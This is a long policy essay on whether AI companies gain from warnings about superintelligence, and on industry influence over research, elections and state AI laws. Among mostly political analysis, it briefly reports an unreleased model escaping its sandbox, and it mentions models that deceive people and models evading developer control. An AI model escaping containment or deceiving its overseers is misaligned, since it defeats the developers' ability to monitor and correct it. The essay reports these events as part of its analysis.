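Even where belief does predict behaviour, one or two of the seven movements are usually enough to explain it. Singularitarianism alone can explain the investment in DeepMind. Longtermism predicts an interest in AI safety, while the Extropians' libertarianism predicts hostility to regulation, so the two predictions cancel out when combined. The acronym TESCREAL still fairly describes a circle of influential people who met at the same events and imagined much the same distant future. Eugenics is part of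 transhumanism's history but explains little about the other movements, and the claim that the shared vision makes companies treat living people worse is still unproven. To predict what a particular donor will do with his money, it is more useful to know which of the seven movements he belongs to and what shares he owns.

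## Do warnings about superintelligence benefit the companies that build it?

The leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all warned that AI might wipe out humanity. Executives rarely talk about their own products this way, and many critics suspect that the warnings are good for business. They may mean any of three things by this, and evidence for one can count against another:

- The advertising claim is that a warning makes the product sound immensely powerful. If so, warnings should attract investors or customers, and companies should avoid any that would put them off.
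- The protection claim is that warnings invite rules which established companies can afford and newcomers can't. If so, companies should ask for such rules and support them when legislators draft them.
- The distraction claim is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention from the harm AI does now. If so, people who hear it should worry less about present harms, or governments and donors should do less about them.

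The claim that warnings about superintelligence serve as advertising owes a lot to Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology. In 2021 he coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about a technology's power and so helps to spread them. He had mainly academics and journalists in mind, such as those who said that social media companies could control people's behaviour, which is roughly what the companies tell advertisers. With superintelligence, the people who promote the technology are often the same people who warn about it.

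### Is a warning an advertisement?

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The AI executives Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis signed it. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) points out that many academics, politicians and philanthropists who did not share the executives' possible self-interest also signed.

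The statement seems unlikely to win customers. An insurance company that wants software to answer complaints has no reason to prefer a supplier that compares AI to a pandemic. Investors are a more plausible audience, since a share pays out only if things go well. James O'Sullivan, in *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (2025), argues that such talk justifies "astronomical valuations" for companies with no consistent path to profit, because normal business measures seem irrelevant to a company building humanity's last invention.

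Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, at about the same time as the warnings appeared. But Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that the warnings caused this growth. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT both attracted the money and made people worry. ChatGPT came out six months before the statement, and investors could try it for themselves.

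Some experimental evidence supports Vinsel's idea. In survey experiments that the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran in 2024, people who had just read headlines about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. So warnings can make AI seem more powerful, at least in its capacity to do harm. The experiments did not test whether people would pay more for it.

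In September 2026, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on a Thursday. That Sunday its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026, *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The timing doesn't help us tell whether the warning came from marketing or real fear. A company that used fear as marketing might well time a warning like this, but people who have just built a much stronger model also have a new reason to be frightened of it.

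The content of some warnings is better evidence of whether they are marketing. In the same week, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic and wrote of his employer and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent and said that the company did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. A marketing department might want people to hear that a product is powerful, but probably not that its makers don't know how to control it. Anthropic was also about seven weeks from filing its prospectus.

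OpenAI has also acted on its warnings. According to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, it paused frontier training in August 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. It paused again in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost". A pause is better evidence of sincerity than an essay because the company gives up more, though perhaps less than it seems. OpenAI was so short of computing power that month that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. A company in that position gives up less by pausing because it can use some of the chips it frees to serve customers.

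### Do warnings bring rules that protect incumbents?

Regulation can protect large companies because many of its costs are fixed. Suppose an AI law requires audits and paperwork that cost any developer $50 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of a large company's $50 billion revenue, but half of a start-up's $100 million. The large company might welcome the law even if it thought the audits useless.

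Altman gave critics good reason to suspect that these warnings benefit AI companies when he told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should consider licensing powerful AI models. Later that month, in *Governance of superintelligence*, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed international inspection of the most advanced projects, but wanted to exempt projects below a high capability threshold from licences and audits. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) makes a similar distinction, proposing few extra rules for existing AI and open-source models and separate treatment for superintelligence.

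A threshold like this greatly weakens the protection claim. The start-up with $100 million in sales would fall below it and pay nothing, while OpenAI would have to comply. The rule could still deter a newcomer that wanted to build the most advanced models, but a company that can spend billions of dollars on training can also afford $50 million for audits.

The companies have not behaved as the protection claim predicts either. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, complained in September 2026 that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists "to do the very opposite". Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that critics made the same complaint about an OpenAI policy paper on superintelligence. One of them, Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode AI, still liked the paper's suggestions on auditing and incident reporting. If the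 companies expected strict rules to protect them from competition, they would have little reason to pay lobbyists to oppose those rules.

O'Sullivan in fact makes nearly the opposite claim. In his account, warnings turn executives into humanity's "reluctant guardians", a role that requires huge investment and "minimal regulation". A company could gain from strict rules or from an absence of rules, but not from both at once, so critics who use the two arguments together need to say which rules they mean. O'Sullivan's own examples don't fit his version very well. He says that President Biden's executive order on AI put its most forceful obligations on large, highly capable models, and the companies he accuses of escaping regulation are the ones that build those models. (President Trump had revoked the order in January 2025, almost a year before O'Sullivan's essay appeared.)

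Warnings may also have helped the companies by encouraging countries to race for an all-powerful AI. A 2023 *Nature* editorial argued that talk of such an AI has this effect, and that the race brings investment and weakens demands for regulation. In September 2026, while OpenAI's scientists were asking for restraint, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". He evidently accepted that AI was immensely powerful and drew the conclusion that best suits an AI company. But rivalry with China might have led him to that conclusion without any talk of extinction.

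### The proposal to limit AI ability

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI models, which would restrict OpenAI's own products (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Then, on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, but also that it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

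One proposal is for AI companies to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it could exceed a limit.

OpenAI suggests measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better model that always gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 2.08 for the first model and 1.39 for the second. Both measures fall as models improve, so a limit on ability would be a figure that companies agreed not to go below.

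Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures, which companies rarely share, and offered to collaborate. But he thought that loss had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit:

- It misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies measure loss after the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to teach it skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems.
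- It is easy to game. A company might, for example, choose a test text that its model happens to predict badly.
- It would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, since they could go on improving a model that way without changing its official score.

Kaplan objects that companies could get round the limit. Someone who wanted a limit only for show would have had no reason to raise this, so it is some evidence that he takes the idea seriously, although a rival might also prefer a measure that suits its own methods.

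### Who would gain from a limit?

Suppose two leading companies each plan to spend $20 billion on a new model. If both build one, they keep about the same share of customers as before. If only one does, it takes customers from the other, so neither will stop alone. If they stop together, each saves $20 billion and loses nothing to its rival, but their customers don't get the better models.

This is true whether or not the models are dangerous, so executives could propose the same agreement out of fear or greed. In September 2026, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow development. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) reports their argument that this could harm paying subscribers. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that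 they based their complaint on public statements. Amodei had written that companies would need an antitrust waiver to coordinate their pace, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. These remarks show that both men wanted to coordinate, but not that they had reached an agreement.

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". An exemption may be unnecessary. One view in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a debate organised by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, is that genuine, narrow safety cooperation can already be distinguished from a cartel under existing law. Pachocki's version may also raise fewer legal problems, because he suggested each company could adopt the limits individually.

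A cartel of AI companies would be hard to keep together. Hoffman (2026), in *An 'AI OPEC' is unlikely*, compares it to the group of oil-producing countries that restricts output to support prices, and notes that Mark Zuckerberg doesn't want to take part. A company outside the agreement could gain more than the members. If the leaders were a year ahead and stopped for eighteen months, an outsider could catch up and pass them. A limit on AI ability is therefore a poor way to protect a lead unless it also binds every competitor that is behind. OpenAI does want shared rules, so that cautious companies don't fall behind.

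How much OpenAI would give up depends mostly on where the first limit is set. The companies would give up a great deal if it were just above their present models, but if it were far above anything they plan to build in the next few years, they would look responsible without giving up anything. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Altman and Brockman did not say where the limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. The education technologist Stephen Downes thought the proposal was a fancy way of saying "there are no limits" (*People must remain in control of the future*, 2026). That is harsh for a first proposal, but OpenAI gives up nothing until somebody names a number.

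### Warnings from people with nothing to sell

The companies did not invent the warnings. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Vernor Vinge worried about machines beyond human control before any of these companies existed, and by 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky had changed his mind about building superintelligence. O'Sullivan traces much of this history himself and then calls the narrative "a strategy for power". Executives can still use an idea they didn't invent, but the history rules out the stronger theory that they made up the danger to sell their products.

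Other people have given up money or status to issue warnings. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on the company. Academics have their own interests, and O'Sullivan is right that young researchers can see which topics attract grants. But a professor who wants a grant to study AI risk doesn't need OpenAI to have a high valuation.

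In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories asked for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, signed. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not, though all three had signed the 2023 statement. Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's founders, led Anthropic's first large funding round and would presumably lose a lot of money if governments adopted the ban.

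The executives thus signed a warning that committed them to nothing and did not sign one that would have ended their main project. Self-interest could explain this, but so could an honest doubt that a ban would work. Altman and his colleagues had already explained their doubts in 2023. They argued that building superintelligence gets cheaper every year and that more people are trying, so stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", which might still fail. Someone can believe this and also believe that AI may kill everybody. However, it is convenient for an AI company that the only remedy its leaders consider hopeless is a ban, which would put it out of business.

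A company's motive can't make its warning false, but it does affect how much anyone should learn from the warning. Suppose you think there is a 10 per cent chance that AI is extremely dangerous. If a company would issue a warning 80 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 60 per cent of the time when it isn't, its warning should raise your estimate only to about 13 per cent (0.08 ÷ 0.62). If an independent scientist would warn 60 per cent of the time when the danger is real and 10 per cent of the time when it isn't, the scientist's warning should raise your estimate to 40 per cent (0.06 ÷ 0.15).

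AI companies can also benefit from reassurance about superintelligence. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that present problems with AI deserve full attention and that he was sceptical of futuristic predictions. Meta was giving away powerful models at the time and had an obvious interest in avoiding rules based on such predictions. Critics who dismiss Altman's warnings because he runs an AI company should, to be consistent, dismiss Clegg's doubts too. They would do better to assess the arguments on both sides.

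### Does talk of extinction make people forget present harms?

Clegg's point is a version of the distraction claim, which also appears in the *Nature* editorial's headline, where readers are told to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher's reply in *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editors' conclusion that such fearmongering is "not constructive". An essay in Undark compares companies that warn about their own technology to Dr. Frankenstein "holding the pitchfork". It argues that they might want the distraction because calling attention to a hypothetical threat takes far less sacrifice than dealing with the harms AI already causes.

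Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such narratives distract ordinary readers from those harms. In 2024, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through the survey company Prolific and balanced for gender and political ideology. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

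Some participants read five headlines, each with an opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate problems such as bias and misinformation, or five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between groups.

Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years and how large the impact would be. If the distraction claim were true of them, people who had read about extinction should have given immediate harms lower ratings than the control group did. These are the differences that Hoes and Gilardi found:

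| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

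Researchers usually take a P value below 0.05 as a sign that a difference is more than luck. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so even if the headlines had no effect, about three or four (69 × 0.05) would have passed that test by luck. They adjusted the P values to allow for this.

Six of the seven changes are increases, whereas distraction would produce falls, but only one change is clearly more than chance. The one fall, of 0.42 points in the second experiment, narrowly missed the threshold for statistical significance and deserves to be taken seriously. It did not recur in the larger third experiment, whose result makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But half the people in the second experiment were British and everyone in the third was American, so the headlines may have affected people in the two countries differently.

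Participants in the third experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to, whichever headlines they had read. Hoes does not seem to have wanted to defend the warnings from criticism, since she called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced the results, according to *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*. That essay argues that one worry about AI usually strengthens another. This makes sense for someone who learns from a story about extinction that AI companies can't fully control their products, and then trusts them less with job applications too.

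### Can warnings distract a legislature?

Participants could rate every harm a ten, whereas a legislature has time to hear only some bills. The experiments also measured opinions immediately after people had read a few headlines, and years of news coverage could have a different effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review published in September 2026, still uses Hoes and Gilardi's result as its evidence that warnings don't distract individuals. The review leaves open whether warnings affect funding, the choice of experts and what regulators pay attention to.

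O'Sullivan thinks warnings about superintelligence benefit the companies that build it. He points out that Britain created a taskforce to study extreme risks from AI while its labour laws failed to keep up with software that manages warehouse workers. But Britain might have neglected those workers anyway, since governments had been slow to regulate such software before they took any interest in superintelligence.

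Swoboda and colleagues looked at what politicians did and found little sign of distraction. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes, and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's order also covered bias, fraud and job losses. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check these examples. They show that politicians can deal with present harms while being warned about extinction, but not how many more bills on present harms California might have passed if its legislators had not spent months on the one Newsom vetoed.

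Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply in *AI Risk Skepticism* that work on safety is not "an either-or issue", because safer machines would help with many of the problems that critics prefer to discuss. This is partly right, since an inspector with the power to examine a model for dangerous abilities could also examine it for racial bias. But inspectors have limited time, and Swoboda and colleagues concede that some measures, such as removing biased text from training data, might do little to prevent extinction.

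Whether warnings about extinction take money from other causes depends on where donors would otherwise have given it. If the warnings lead a foundation with a fixed budget of $100 million for technology policy to move $20 million from algorithmic bias to extinction risk, work on bias loses $20 million. If a software billionaire who has never given to either cause reads about extinction and donates $20 million to prevent it, work on bias loses nothing. Grants for AI safety rise by the same amount in both cases, so a researcher would have to follow individual donors over time and see whether their grants for present harms fell when their grants for extinction risk rose.

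## How much do promoters shape research and law?

A donor can change what researchers study by paying for it. AI companies can also influence research by owning the computers, because a researcher cannot train a large model without thousands of chips. The companies have less control over law, because legislators also listen to voters, unions and other industries, and people in the AI industry have spent millions of dollars opposing one another.

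### Who owns the computers?

In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students could still win a major image-recognition contest with two graphics cards. In *Science* in 2023, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described how quickly companies had taken over since then. MIT Sloan quotes Thompson as saying that people might worry about academics getting "priced out", and that this was in fact happening. The researchers' follow-up article, Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, gives these figures:

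| Industry's share | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at leading conferences with an industry co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
| The largest AI models | 11% (2010) | 96% (2021) |
| Top results on 20 benchmarks, alone or with universities | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

American agencies outside defence set aside about $1.5 billion for AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

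Companies still lead in developing AI models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies made 87 and universities made one. Most of the rest were joint projects. The research group Epoch AI chooses the notable models by hand, so the count is not exhaustive. Academics still dominate publishing, with 68 per cent of AI publications in 2024, compared with 11 per cent from industry.

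Companies also fund a fairly small share of academic AI papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examines the funding acknowledged in about 49,800 papers from ten leading conferences. The share acknowledging company funding rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits funded about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022.

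Those company-funded papers had a disproportionate influence. About 12 per cent had a high citation impact, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with none. Company money may help a paper get noticed, or companies may choose to fund people who already write influential papers. The count also leaves out much of the companies' own research, because their staff often have no outside funder to acknowledge.

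### How a shortage of chips changes the question

If a company trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, a university department with 64 of the same chips would need about 385 years to repeat the work (100,000 × 90 ÷ 64 days). A doctoral student who wants to know why large models sometimes deceive people therefore can't train several of them on different data and compare the results. She can study a much smaller model and hope the findings carry over, or test a finished model that a company rents out.

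Both are useful, but the company chose the data for the finished model and may change or withdraw the model before anyone can repeat her experiment. She usually can't check how the company made the model either. According to Stanford HAI, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code.

Companies also influence academic work in less direct ways. Students who hope to work for a company have good reason to learn the methods it uses. When a company sets a record on a benchmark, other researchers may try to beat it and neglect problems that have no benchmark. Brookings cites research suggesting that private-sector AI researchers concentrate on methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and give less attention to ethics and to uses such as health care.

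Industry's share of AI models and research staff is strong evidence of corporate power over research, but much weaker evidence that promises about superintelligence changed what researchers do. A company that only wanted better search and translation would also buy chips and hire professors. The promises probably influenced research indirectly, by raising some of the money that paid for the chips.

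Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson want governments to provide public computing, better pay for academics and easier immigration for researchers. The American plan they discuss would have cost $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year, less than a third of what Google spent on DeepMind in 2019. Their own work shows that a funder doesn't always control the conclusions, since Thompson's project at MIT takes money from Microsoft, IBM and Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Open Philanthropy's grants.

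### Should AGI be the goal?

Promoters' ideas have had a more visible effect on what researchers call their goal. In the 2000s "artificial general intelligence" was the term of a small group around Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg, and it is now common enough that other researchers campaign against it. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that a single overarching goal is bad for the field and that AGI is a poor choice of one. The sixteen authors include researchers at Google and the AI company Hugging Face. They describe six "traps" that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

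- People use the same term for different goals and wrongly think they agree.
- A vague goal leads to bad science, because nobody can say which result would count against a claim.
- A definition can look purely technical when it depends on values. OpenAI's, for example, is about "economically valuable work".
- Luck or money can lead researchers to adopt a goal that has little merit.
- Researchers aim for a "general" system and put off deciding what it should actually do.
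- People without enormous computers, and experts in other fields, get little say in the goal.

They recommend that researchers choose specific goals, pursue many of them at once and let more people help to choose.

As the authors accept, most of these problems also occur in AI research unrelated to AGI. They support their case with examples but do not compare AGI research with similar work that has another goal, so it is hard to tell how much harm the term does. Their complaint about vagueness is the most convincing, since companies still disagree about what AGI means.

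Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this problem by defining the term better in *A Definition of AGI*. They used the range and skill of a well-educated adult's thinking as their standard. Their co-authors include the AI sceptic Gary Marcus as well as Yoshua Bengio and Jaan Tallinn, so people with very different expectations can agree on a definition. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues had already argued that a better definition would not be enough, because it would still give the field one goal when it needs several, and the word would still let people imagine a utopia or a disaster "in ways that support their calls for more power and resources".

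In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues object that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but he plays badly by computer standards. Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk have replied that a brain could learn anything computable if it had enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains are short of all three. Both sides may be right, because Hassabis and Musk are describing an idealised brain and their critics a real one.

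Goldfeder's group would replace the goal of AGI with AI that can learn to outdo people at anything important they do, and can also do important things they can't. But somebody would have to decide what is important, so the new goal keeps some of the old one's vagueness. The group also thinks the new goal favours "world models", systems that predict how their surroundings will change. Yann LeCun, a co-author, has promoted these for years and left Meta to start a company that builds them. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026) goes further and proposes that funders should have to explain why general intelligence is valuable at all.

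Position papers, which argue about a field's direction, may not change much by themselves. *An Investigation of the NeurIPS and ICML 2025 Position Tracks* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2026) examined 191 of them. About three-quarters proposed improving an existing practice, and only 33 proposed a new direction. Yang, Li and Liu think research agendas "rarely shift through argument alone" and usually need something others can build on or test, such as the Transformer. They picked their historical examples by hand, so this is more a plausible suggestion than a finding.

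Promoters can shape research by giving others specific problems to work on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and others, described five kinds of problem and suggested experiments on each, so a graduate student could start work without having an opinion about superintelligence. Yang and colleagues credit the paper with structuring much of the later research on alignment.

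### Reaching officials

The most familiar way companies and donors influence law is lobbying, or paying people to persuade officials. OpenAI's reported spending on lobbying the American federal government rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. These sums are small for Washington. Meta spent about $24 million in 2024, though its lobbying covered many subjects besides AI.

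People also move between AI companies and government. Michael Kratsios, who had worked for Peter Thiel's investment firm and then for Scale AI, became President Trump's science adviser in 2025. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz to advise the White House on AI. Under President Biden, Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, took charge of safety at the US AI Safety Institute. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, later joined Anthropic.

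Governments need people who understand AI, and many such people have worked for AI companies. Trump presumably hired investors because he already wanted light regulation, so a former employer's influence is hard to separate from his own choice.

Policy fellowships are a cheaper way to influence policy. The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays specialists to work in congressional offices and federal agencies, so a senator who can't afford an AI specialist can get one free. In 2022, Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. A fellow may suggest witnesses for a hearing or explain a bill, and can therefore affect which risks the senator hears about without ever recommending a vote. Critics objected that this gave one donor's worries about catastrophe too much prominence. Horizon says it doesn't direct what its fellows advise.

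### The 2026 elections

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors.

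A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on the condition that it not use the money for elections.

The networks spent most heavily on one candidate, Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act on AI safety and ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. (Sledge puts the total slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes Bores as later saying that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

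After that the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that by late October only 5 per cent of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The biggest exception was South Carolina's Senate race, where committees linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million, by Stan's count, on the Republican Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", defeated her.

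Public First also had losses. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that it spent $960,000 in a primary on an Alabama Republican who lost in November. In Colorado, it helped a Democrat unseat a Republican congressman. But the Democrats won control of Congress that year (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*), and most Republicans with either network's support lost. A national swing to the Democrats could explain many of these results without AI being a factor.

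Win rates are a poor measure of influence, since a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who are sure to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's political network and the model for Leading the Future, said its candidates had won 86 of 93 races. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that they had won only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

Political money may also influence legislators before anyone votes. A legislator who saw Bores face an $8 million campaign might decide not to sponsor an AI bill, and election results would not show that decision. This threat weakens if the big spenders keep losing. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

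### What studies of AI politics find

Some scholars look for influence in the stories people tell about AI. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps: MIRI's account of the danger of superintelligence, Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* and the research philosophy of DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute. They asked what future each text described, who would gain or lose, what part science played and how much choice people would have. They concluded that all three visions could narrow the range of policies governments consider by making the path of AI seem fixed.

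That is a fair reading of Andreessen but not of MIRI or DAIR. MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves write that DAIR sees AI as something people can reshape or reject. Three texts also can't show what legislators did after reading them. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises of AGI make regulation seem obsolete, but his evidence is also only what the promoters say.

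In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI, with at least two of the three researchers reading each paper. They found many bold claims with little support, and little interest in politics or the power of large companies. They also say that the idea of existential risk already influences policy. In September 2023, four months after AI executives and scientists signed the statement on extinction, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated its warning to the European Parliament. In 2024 the Commission made Bengio a chair of one of the groups writing its code of practice for AI models.

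These are good examples of agenda-setting, though they come from outside the 81 papers and don't show what rules the Commission adopted as a result. A third example, from Bareis and colleagues, is much less convincing. They say that Thiel's and Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance helped put existential risk at the centre of American policy. But Vance told a Paris summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which is much closer to what Andreessen wanted.

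### California and New York

A better test of promoters' influence on law is to compare what they asked for with the laws that followed. In 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic harm from the most expensive AI models. The Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction, helped to draft it. Musk supported the bill, and after amendments Anthropic decided that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it.

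The legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. The companies got the veto they wanted, but allies such as the congresswoman Nancy Pelosi and the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li had opposed the bill for other reasons. Newsom then asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice. In September 2025 he signed Wiener's milder SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

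New York followed a similar course. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after its sponsors agreed to weaken it. The main differences are as follows:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act, final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models that cost over $100 million to train | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Developers that spent over $100 million on training | Developers with revenue over $500 million |
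| Bans release of a model with an unreasonable risk of disaster | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a model that cost $1 billion to train could have reached $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. California also dropped a requirement for yearly outside audits. The enacted laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and, in California, protect employees who raise concerns. Several leading companies were already publishing such plans voluntarily, so they gave up fairly little.

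People worried about superintelligence had more success in influencing which problem the law addressed. SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. It lists an AI model evading its developer's control as one way this could happen. A state legislature would have been very unlikely to put that into law in 2015. As with the 2002 American report on converging technologies, advocates got officials to take up their issue but did not get the response they wanted.

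The RAISE Act also makes it hard to treat even one company as having a single position. OpenAI expressed support for the final version. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helped fund, then spent millions to keep one of the law's authors out of Congress.

### The attempt to override the states

OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and other companies also asked Washington to override state AI laws. A company that operates in fifty states has a reasonable argument for wanting one set of rules. But Congress had not passed a comparable AI safety law, so overriding the states first would have left companies with few rules.

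In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, as part of a large budget bill. Amodei publicly opposed the ban as too blunt. Many state officials from both parties also opposed it, as did groups concerned with children's safety and musicians' rights. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. With so many opponents, the ban would probably have failed without Amodei. Supporters tried again in a defence bill that autumn, but failed.

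The president then gave them part of what they wanted. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law. California's SB 53 came into force the next month, and by November 2026 New York had opened registration for companies that its RAISE Act will cover from January 2027.

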